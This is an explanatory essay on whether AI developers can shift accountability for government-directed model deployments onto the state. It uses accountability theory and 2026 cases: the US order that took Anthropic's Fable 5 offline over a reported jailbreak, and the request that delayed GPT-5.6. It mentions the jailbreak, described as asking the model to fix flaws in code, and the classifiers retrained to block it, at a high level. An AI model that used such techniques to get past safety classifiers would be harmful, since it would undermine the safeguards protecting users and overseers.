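# Whether AI developers can shift accountability for government-directed deployments onto the state

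## What it means to say that the government decided

In June 2026 OpenAI said that, at the US government's request, it was limiting the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. In July a White House official said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*.

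AI developers train models, the software underneath products such as ChatGPT, and then deploy them: they give customers access, set conditions and often run the model on computers they control. States now restrict who may have a model, buy access for their ministries and armed forces, and use models in intelligence work and in war. A deployment is government-directed when a state has ordered, requested or contracted for a model's release, restriction, modification or use. If such a deployment harms someone or locks out paying customers, the developer can say that the government decided. German industrialists made a version of this argument before American judges at Nuremberg in the 1940s. How far it succeeds depends on which kind of accountability the company wants to avoid, because people use the word for at least three different things.

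### Accountability, responsibility and liability

The Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability in the strict sense as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens counts informal consequences, such as a career ruined by bad publicity, as well as fines. If no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information. A company that publishes a statement about a controversial release does not become accountable by doing so, because nobody can make it answer further questions.

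Bovens also separates accountability from the wider notion of control, which includes orders, laws and financial incentives that steer conduct in advance. A ministry that orders a company to withdraw a product controls the withdrawal, but giving the order does not make the ministry answerable to anyone for it. Whether it ever has to answer depends on courts, legislatures and the press, and a very forceful order may come from an office that none of them can easily hold to account.

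Responsibility is having contributed to an outcome in a way that makes praise or blame fitting, whether or not anyone can demand an answer. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows that responsibility, liability and accountability do not always fall on the same people. In April 2010 a drilling rig that BP operated in the Gulf of Mexico exploded, killing eleven workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. The US government made BP manage the clean-up and compensate the victims, so BP bore a large liability. Yet the American political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that officials at the federal agency regulating the drilling may have been as responsible as many people at BP, since they had granted so many exceptions and overlooked so many violations. The presidential commission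 that investigated the spill criticised the companies and the regulator, but it did not try to assign specific blame for the mistakes it catalogued. A supervisor who had ignored an early warning could therefore be responsible for part of what happened without being held accountable for it in that inquiry.

Thompson wants accountability to match responsibility, so that the people who answer for a failure are the ones who contributed to it. Nothing guarantees this, and a company backed by a government has more opportunity than most to avoid answering for failures it contributed to.

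### Orders, requests and contracts

Governments direct companies in different ways, and these leave a company very different amounts of room.

An order is an instruction that a company cannot lawfully disobey. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic disputed the order but, as Fortune (2026) reported, had to take the models offline. Even under an order, a company still decides whether to go to court and often has a say in how it complies.

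A request has no legal force, so a company's freedom to refuse depends on what it expects to happen if it does. The state is often also a customer, a regulator and the author of the export rules, so a request can imply a threat that no official states. OpenAI received its request in the same month that Anthropic received its order. According to a source in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, Washington cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. That is thin evidence, but if the source is right, OpenAI was legally free to refuse but had been warned not to. A company can also benefit from a government request. If it would have delayed a release anyway, for more testing or for lack of computing power, the request gives it an explanation to offer its customers.

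Under a contract, the company agrees to terms in return for payment. It can bargain or walk away before signing, but afterwards the terms bind it, and refusing may be a breach. It therefore has the most freedom to choose early on, perhaps years before anyone knows which operation the model will be used for. A supplier may be right that it has no say over how a ministry uses its product, but it may have given up that say by signing the contract.

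In practice the forms overlap. An official may ask first and order later, or threaten to cancel a contract when the supplier refuses a request the contract does not cover.

### Decided what?

"The government decided" can refer to four separate choices: to build a capability, to release or withhold a model, to set limits on its use, and to use it in a particular operation. The last is an operational decision, meaning a choice about a single mission or action, such as what to strike.

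Suppose a defence ministry buys a model that summarises intercepted messages. The model misreads a dialect, and an officer relying on its summary orders a strike on the wrong house. The officer decided to strike, but the developer had decided to build a model that it said could handle that language, and to supply it to the ministry. The developer had also decided how thoroughly to test it. The developer and the ministry had agreed in the contract what limits would apply, such as whether a human linguist had to check a summary before anyone acted on it. "The government decided" is therefore true of the strike, false of the testing, and only partly true of the limits.

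This is why it helps to describe an outcome narrowly. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, illustrates this with the oil spill. It may be impossible to identify anyone as the cause of "the environmental harm", but particular people can be identified as the cause of the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Likewise, "the harm done by military AI" is too large for anyone to have caused, but somebody at the developer signed off a model without testing it on the dialect. A narrow description can also protect a company. A developer that tested its model properly, and whose customer then broke an agreed limit, has a good defence against a charge about the strike.

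A developer that runs the model on its own servers also keeps making choices after delivery. It can alter, restrict or cut off the model at any time, so leaving it running is a choice too. By contrast, a firm that sells a truck to an army, like most makers of ordinary equipment, has made most of its decisions by the day of delivery.

### The problem of many hands

When several people or organisations make these choices, each can point to another. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) named this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's policy that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The usual remedies are to blame the leader or to blame the whole group, and Thompson thinks that both distort the idea of responsibility. A leader who ritually "takes responsibility" tends to suffer few consequences, and the search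 for anyone else responsible often stops there. Blaming the group treats the person who designed a policy and the person who filed the papers as equally responsible.

The problem of many hands is worse in one respect when a state and a company are both involved, because they answer to different forums. Bovens has a companion phrase, the problem of many eyes, for the position of a public body that must satisfy several forums, each with its own standards. Legislators question a ministry about policy, while a court hears a claim against a company about its legal duties and may have no power over the ministry. A forum that can examine only one of the two may accept in good faith that the other made the decision.

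Thompson proposes testing each contributor separately. In *Designing Responsibility* he asks whether a person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He writes mainly about individuals, so applying the tests to whole companies extends his argument. But he does not object to holding organisations responsible as well, and companies use the excuses he examines.

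One excuse is that if the supplier had refused the contract, a competitor would have signed it. Thompson replies that if this excuse clears the first supplier, it also clears the competitor, who could point to a third, and so on until nobody is responsible for something that somebody plainly did. The supplier may be right about the competitor, and that may even be a decent reason to take the contract, but the supplier still took it.

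"I had no choice" is a better excuse, but Thompson advises against taking it literally. Officials who say it usually mean that they did not choose the options in front of them. He borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. A captain who gives up the cargo has still made a choice, and most people would think it a good one. On this view, a narrow range of options does not cancel responsibility, but anyone judging the decision must say what the realistic options were. Thompson likewise accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it, if mistakes of that kind were likely.

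### Why one party's share need not shrink

The state can take on responsibility without reducing the company's, because responsibility does not have to add up to a fixed total. Talk of "shifting" it assumes such a total, which is roughly how damages work. When a court divides damages between two wrongdoers, their payments normally have to add up to the victim's loss, so one pays less if the other pays more. But if two lifeguards each leave the same beach without telling the other, and a swimmer drowns whom either could have saved, neither becomes half as responsible on learning that the other had left too.

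Some contributions to a harm are only partial. Suppose a builder puts up a weak dam, a water authority overfills the reservoir, and the dam bursts, though neither fault alone would have burst it. The builder did less to cause this flood than if the dam had given way on an ordinary day. If a freak rainstorm had overfilled the reservoir instead, the builder's contribution would be just as large, although nobody else would be to blame. The size of that contribution depends on how much the weak dam did to cause the flood, whether or not anyone else was at fault.

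Government direction can reduce a company's responsibility in the same indirect way. If an order left no real alternative, the company may bear little or no responsibility for complying, because it could not have done otherwise. The state's own responsibility, however heavy, does not reduce the company's. For example, an accountant who falsifies the books because her manager has threatened to cancel her holiday is hardly relieved of responsibility, even though the manager is fully responsible for demanding it. Many people nevertheless believe that whoever makes a threat takes over the responsibility of the person threatened, since the one who threatens is usually the worse of the two. A developer that points to the government therefore still has to establish something about itself, such as that it could not refuse, could not have known, or played a part that made little difference. An order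 to withdraw a model, even an irresistible one, does not reduce the developer's responsibility for having built it.

### Five questions for each case

To assign accountability, we first need to establish who made the choice and which of the four choices it was. The record is often poor on this, partly because the people who know have an interest in the answer. We then need to establish whether the company could have refused, and with what consequences. It might have faced prosecution, a lost contract, exclusion from future government work or an awkward phone call. A company that says it had "no choice" in all of these cases is asking for the same excuse despite very different consequences.

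A company's decision to supply a model can look reasonable at the time but be judged differently in light of what the company later knew and controlled. A developer whose model runs on a classified network may see very little of how officers use it, while one that hosts the model itself may have detailed records of that use and be able to stop it. If a developer learns of a harmful use and continues to supply the model, it has made a new decision that the original order or contract may not explain.

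A company disowns a decision when it says publicly that the decision was the government's, whether or not it adds that it disagrees. Such a statement can help a legislature or a court find the right person to question, but a company can also use it to cut off further questions about the decision. Whether a company ought to make such a statement is a separate moral question that involves complicity.

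The exchange over GPT-5.6 is a rather discouraging example of who actually has to answer, to whom, and with what at stake. Bovens accepts that journalists can act as a forum and that bad publicity is a consequence, so a White House statement to a reporter has some value as an account. But Axios did not name the official who made the statement, so that official had little bad publicity to fear.

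## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had better grounds than OpenAI for saying that the decision was the government's, because the instruction it received in June 2026 was an order backed by a threat of criminal penalties. But a few hours earlier, officials had made much the same request without legal force, and Anthropic had kept its models running. Anthropic also had to decide how to carry out an order that, as written, applied only to exports and foreigners.

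### Launch, warning and shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted organisations that wanted to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. A broad enough jailbreak, or way around these safeguards, would in effect give the public access to Mythos.

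Two days after the launch, Amazon told the government that it had found a jailbreak. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1:15 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security concern that they did not define. *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, attributes this to people briefed on the discussions.

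The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", according to the text in Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about ten that night, Anthropic had cut off every customer, including Americans.

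Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

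### What Anthropic told the public

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which disowned the decision. Anthropic identified the order, the kind of authority behind it, the exact time it arrived and the people it covered. The company said it was complying but disputed the evidence. As far as Anthropic understood, the supposed jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and it had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic also said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts.

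Anthropic described a process it would accept, which distinguished its objection to this order from an objection to being regulated at all. Critics could hold the company to that standard if a better process one day produced a decision against it. The government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted. Until Bloomberg printed the letter on 16 June, outsiders who wanted to question the decision therefore relied largely on the company's description of it.

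Anthropic was less forthcoming about the hours before 5:21 p.m. It had already received a request and had left the models running. Its statement left out the 90-minute deadline and the earlier talks, so a customer reading it would have thought that the dispute began with a binding order. Leaving the models running was Anthropic's own decision, which the later order does not explain, though it may well have been right. Officials had not told the company what the threat was, and the Commerce Department's own review of Fable had not revealed significant concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

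### The government's account

Lutnick wrote that the models might end up with military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why he thought so. The public argument was mostly about the jailbreak, and the fullest version from a named person came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently stepped down as the administration's AI "czar" but still co-chaired a presidential advisory council. In a social media post on 13 June, based on conversations with people inside and outside government, Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He wrote that Amodei refused and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". He also wrote that the next move was up to Anthropic, according to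 Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a White House official making a similar plea that "our hands were tied". So the government also disowned the shutdown, and each side said the other had left it no choice. But officials had some choice, since they could have given Anthropic more than 90 minutes or told it what the threat was. If they believed attackers were about to exploit a dangerous jailbreak, they had a reason to hurry, but then they should defend the decision on that ground rather than deny having made one.

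Sacks's claim that Amodei refused is still in dispute. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that the problem was not real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue, and a person briefed on Amodei's conversations told the New York Times that the company was happy to discuss the concerns. These accounts could both be true if the two sides are describing different hours of the same day. The models were still running when the 90 minutes ran out, so Anthropic did not withdraw them on request, but it is unclear whether it also refused to fix them.

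The sources also disagree about whether the government had cleared Fable for release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval. A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and nobody objected. Administration officials say the company failed to honour an executive order of 2 June, but that order only asked developers to submit models for voluntary review and gave the government no formal power to approve them. Even if an official told Anthropic that Fable looked fine, the release on 9 June was the company's own decision, and Anthropic made it while acknowledging that somebody would probably jailbreak the model eventually.

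The public evidence on how serious the jailbreak was favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic tested eight models, some much weaker than Fable, and found that all of them could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, said the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity specialists signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Perhaps most tellingly, several people familiar with the talks, apparently including officials, told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's best model at the time had the same capabilities. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but the results are not public.

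The White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had obtained Mythos, according to a person quoted by the news site Semafor. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not mentioned Chinese access during the talks about the jailbreak. Some weeks earlier, though, the administration had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing a threat. If suspicion about China did drive the decision, Anthropic spent 12 June rebutting only part of the case against it.

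### What the order required and what Anthropic chose

Lutnick required a licence for exports and for access by foreigners, and explained how to apply for one. He did not order a general shutdown. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the regulations' definition of a "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents. On that reading, Anthropic could keep serving citizens and green-card holders inside the United States. Many people assumed the restriction was broader. Anthropic wrote of "any foreign national", and a former official complained that Canadians with US green cards could no longer use leading American models.

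Anthropic wrote in its statement that the "net effect" of the order was that the company "must" disable the models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the reason more fully: the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Formally, then, Anthropic chose to cut off Americans, though it did so within a few hours and while facing possible criminal penalties.

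The inability may have been Anthropic's own fault, since the company had built a product that did not require knowing its users' nationality. But published government advice gave it little reason to build anything else. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no underlying technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that companies across the industry relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June.

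Checking customers' passports would not have solved the problem. Many businesses connect Claude to their own software, so a foreign employee can use Fable indirectly through a sales or coding tool. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that such indirect use could also break the rules. Anthropic would therefore also have needed to know the nationality of its customers' staff.

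Still, the earlier threat of export controls had given Anthropic some notice, and a cautious company might have used those weeks to plan for a partial shutdown. But that threat concerned a single foreign organisation, which Anthropic could simply cut off. The excuse is also weaker for Mythos 5, because only a few known organisations had it. Anthropic could have asked each of them to restrict it to American staff, though it could hardly have done so in one evening.

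The lack of real-time checks also doesn't fully explain why Americans went without Fable for the next eighteen days. Anthropic didn't mention in either statement that it had tried to restore access for people whose status it could establish more slowly. A conversation between Amodei and Lutnick may explain why. According to one unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amodei read the letter, realised that the models would have to come offline, and called Lutnick back. Lutnick reportedly replied that this was the goal. The account has only one source, but it fits the afternoon's demand that Anthropic take both models down completely. If it is right, Anthropic could have restored Fable for Americans without breaking the order as written, but this would have defied Lutnick's wishes, and he could have sent another letter.

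It would also mean that Lutnick shares responsibility for the part of the shutdown that he did not put in writing. Export law gives the Commerce Department no obvious power to stop an American company from serving American citizens in the United States. But he could get the same result by restricting foreigners' access to a product that had no way to separate foreign users from American ones. Anthropic's word "must" overstated what the letter required, but it probably described fairly what Lutnick expected the company to do.

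Developers will find the same excuse harder to use next time, because they now know that the government may demand that they distinguish users by nationality at a few hours' notice. A developer that hasn't prepared for this will have chosen not to. That choice might be a good one, since collecting identity documents from millions of people seriously harms privacy, but the developer would have to defend it as its own.

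### The terms of return

Before Fable came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier for it that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company admitted that the change would also block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It accepted this drawback even though it maintained in the same announcement that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

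It is hard to establish how much of this the government dictated. Anthropic wrote that it had moved quickly and worked closely with officials, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. A US official, however, told Axios that Anthropic's engineers came to Washington to show that they had already solved the problem, and that CAISI and the National Security Agency then told them the changes were not good enough. A programmer whose harmless request Fable now blocks cannot tell whether it failed Anthropic's standard or the government's. Anthropic had clearly distinguished its own judgement from the government's on 12 June, but by 30 June it no longer did so.

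Anthropic also made promises about future models. Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic published a longer list. It offered the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and rapid warning of serious jailbreaks. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and help developing a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

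Lutnick announced on the social network X that the controls had ended, and Anthropic confirmed it shortly afterwards (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). Most of the public detail about what had changed came from the company. If Anthropic delays or alters its next model after government testing, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it followed its own judgement or acted to avoid another letter.

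### Who had to justify the order

Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, an American software company with employees in Canada, brought the first known legal challenge, suing the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded the department's legal powers. Anthropic had cut off the service, but Legion blamed the government, which suggests that Anthropic's public explanation had persuaded at least one customer.

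Legion had a serious argument that letting foreigners in the United States use Fable was not an export. Under export rules, giving them controlled technology can count as an export, but only if somebody "releases" the technology. People who use Fable receive answers without ever seeing the code or the numerical weights that make up the model. The government could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers. The essay in the Harvard Law Review doubts that this would suffice, because the rules already allow companies to give foreigners in the United States compiled programs, which a determined engineer can also reverse-engineer. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so there was no longer a restriction for a judge to suspend. Anthropic could have brought a similar case but chose to negotiate, which got its models back fairly quickly but left the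 legality of the order unsettled.

Members of Congress questioned the order but did not get good answers. On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same capability, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily before the order, and who in the administration would decide when access could resume. They requested a reply by 26 June. In August senators were still raising concerns about process and transparency (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

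One official did face questions about the order in person. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handled it, and he appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. The hearing was on a budget in which his agency wanted 147% more money for enforcement, so members had some power to impose consequences, which Bovens requires for accountability in the strict sense. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler acknowledged that the order had gone through no interagency review but said that it had not needed one. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had analysed the risk itself, he referred the committee to CAISI, another office in the same department, saying that such assessments were its job.

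Lutnick, who signed the order, spoke about it mainly in letters, posts and interviews. In September he said Anthropic had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Kessler had been franker about what the episode meant for other developers. When a congressman asked him how the government could compel the next company to come forward under a voluntary scheme, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models.

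## The US request that delayed GPT-5.6

OpenAI was already showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 on 12 June. OpenAI received no such order, but two White House offices asked it to temporarily withhold the model from most customers, and it agreed. The White House has since denied that it decided anything.

### The executive order of 2 June

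President Trump had signed an executive order ten days before the Fable shutdown on how the government would examine powerful new models. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* described a leaked draft under which developers might have had to hand over models three months before launch. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is milder. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners" (organisations that get a model before the public does). Developers and officials are to "collaborate" in selecting those partners.

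Trump gave officials 60 days to design this scheme, so it did not yet exist in late June. Whoever asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 had no set procedure to follow.

The order also states that nothing in its section on new models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials have since cited this clause to show that companies are free to release what they like. But Trump only declined to create a new licensing power. Another clause preserves all existing legal powers of agencies, including the export controls that Lutnick used against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer pressured to submit a model could not sue on the ground that the president had called the scheme voluntary.

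The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned clients in June that the voluntary arrangements could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". Developers seem to have thought about this by May, when Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that leading companies were cooperating with the White House partly "to avoid more draconian steps".

### From Altman's memo to the public release

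OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch.

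On Wednesday 24 June Altman told his staff that only a small group of partners would get the model at first, because the government had asked for this. He also spoke that day to Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays reporting by The Information, Lutnick called after OpenAI had shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials, and warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off. Axios' source described the conversation more gently, saying that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. In both accounts, Lutnick expected approvals that the president's order did not require.

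Altman told staff in a memo the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but it had not expected so short a list or that officials would want to approve every company on it. During the preview, the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, examined the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

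### Two accounts of who decided

OpenAI wrote in its 26 June announcement that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

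The White House responded on 7 July to the report that the government had approved GPT-5.6's release. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when to release a model and to whom. This contradicts Altman's claim that the government was choosing OpenAI's customers.

These statements contradict each other less than they seem to. The official denied that OpenAI needed permission, and legally it did not. In the published remarks, the official did not deny that two White House offices had made a request, and OpenAI said only that the government had asked. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The official went too far only in claiming that these decisions rest "entirely" with the companies. If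 officials reviewed a list of customers and approved some of them, they helped decide the scope of the release. David Sacks, who had defended the action against Fable, evidently thought so too. After the GPT-5.6 request, he warned that the country was departing from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

How much officials decided is harder to establish, partly because OpenAI described the arrangement in three different ways. Altman told staff that the government was approving each customer. The company told reporters that it shared names and the government gave feedback. Its public announcement said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". If officials were approving customers, they could reject one; if they were giving feedback, OpenAI could overrule them; and if they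 were only being notified, they had no say. A case in which officials objected to a customer would show which description was right, depending on whether OpenAI supplied it anyway, but none of the public accounts mentions one. OpenAI also did not name the partners, so a business that was left out could not tell whether officials had rejected it or OpenAI had never put it forward.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to go slowly. It said in the same announcement that GPT-5.6 fell short of the "critical" level on the company's scale of cyber risk. In tests, the model found flaws in web browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. But OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way of combining a model with other tools, and it gave this as a reason for "a phased release". Its human testers planned to keep trying to break the safeguards for another two weeks. The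 company also wanted to use the preview to learn how often those safeguards would block legitimate work.

OpenAI might therefore have staged the release anyway. It never said how many customers would have had the model on 26 June if the government hadn't asked for a limit, so outsiders can't measure how much difference the request made. If Altman's memo was accurate, his complaint about officials picking customers is well founded, but the government may not have been responsible for the whole delay.

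### Whether OpenAI could have refused

The best evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had refused is Anthropic's experience. Anthropic had kept Fable running after a request and received an order within hours. OpenAI was considering its own request less than two weeks later, and Lutnick, the secretary who had signed that order, was on the phone. He could have tried to use the same export controls on GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that they now did this with models of that calibre. Insurance Journal (2026) had already concluded on 15 June that the government was willing to use extraordinary powers to compel developers, despite what Trump had promised at the start of the month.

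Nobody has reported that an official explicitly threatened OpenAI with an order. The account of Lutnick's warning relies on unnamed sources, and the warning was about sign-off from more agencies rather than a penalty. OpenAI was also in a stronger position than Anthropic had been, because officials had known about GPT-5.6 for weeks and nobody had reported a jailbreak in a product that millions of people could already use. The administration's own allies in the technology industry were criticizing it over Fable, so it might have hesitated to take the same action again.

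An outright refusal would still have been a considerable risk. It would probably have led to an order or a long dispute with the department that could issue one. OpenAI had also confidentially filed to go public, and investors dislike the idea that a government can take a company's best product off the market. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish" for AI companies.

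OpenAI had options between refusing and agreeing to everything. It could have asked officials to put the request and their criteria in writing, and then published both. It could have accepted a limit on the number of customers but insisted on choosing them itself. It could also have withheld the model from everyone until testing was over. Waiting would have been worse for the companies that got early access, some of which may have needed the model to find flaws in their own systems, but officials would not have been choosing among OpenAI's customers. OpenAI may have tried some of this in private. Altman wrote in his memo that the company had told the government this arrangement was not its preferred long-term approach.

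Altman said he agreed because it was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. That is a judgement about the company's interests, and it looks like a good one. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in a restricted preview, while Anthropic had to withdraw Fable from paying customers for more than two weeks. Like Thompson's sea captain, OpenAI is responsible for its choice, and the pressure it faced makes that choice easy to defend. American courts have a constitutional test for when informal pressure becomes coercion, but OpenAI complied rather than ask a judge to apply it.

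### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

Five days after GPT-5.6 reached the public, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Trump had called for in the June order. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that it was meant to stop companies from wasting effort on the same flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and get them fixed. The White House declined to name the companies taking part. The clause of the order that created the clearinghouse gives it no role in deciding who may have access to a model.

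Later that week the television network CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need the government's explicit approval for the partner lists of their early-access programmes, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter. The programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, gave early access to models with strong cyber skills, and until then the companies had chosen the members themselves. One source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these decisions. A White House official answered that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that taking part was voluntary.

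As with GPT-5.6, the official denied something slightly different from what the sources had claimed. A government that approves the list of early customers can truthfully say it does not approve releases, even though the list determines almost everything about the release at that stage. Still, CNBC's sources are unnamed, and only one of them connected the approvals to Gold Eagle.

Trump's order does provide for something similar in another clause, on collaborating to select trusted partners. That collaboration amounts to government approval if officials make the final decision, but only to advice if the developer does. The framework that the administration was due to produce by early August was the natural place to specify who decides.

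### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an official announced that the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day White House staff went through the text with a group of companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but everyone else has had to rely on leaks to learn about it.

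People briefed on those meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios, which reported them in *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed-source models, which only their developers can copy and modify, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment and employees have only limited access to it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. A group of officials conducts the review, rather than a single agency.

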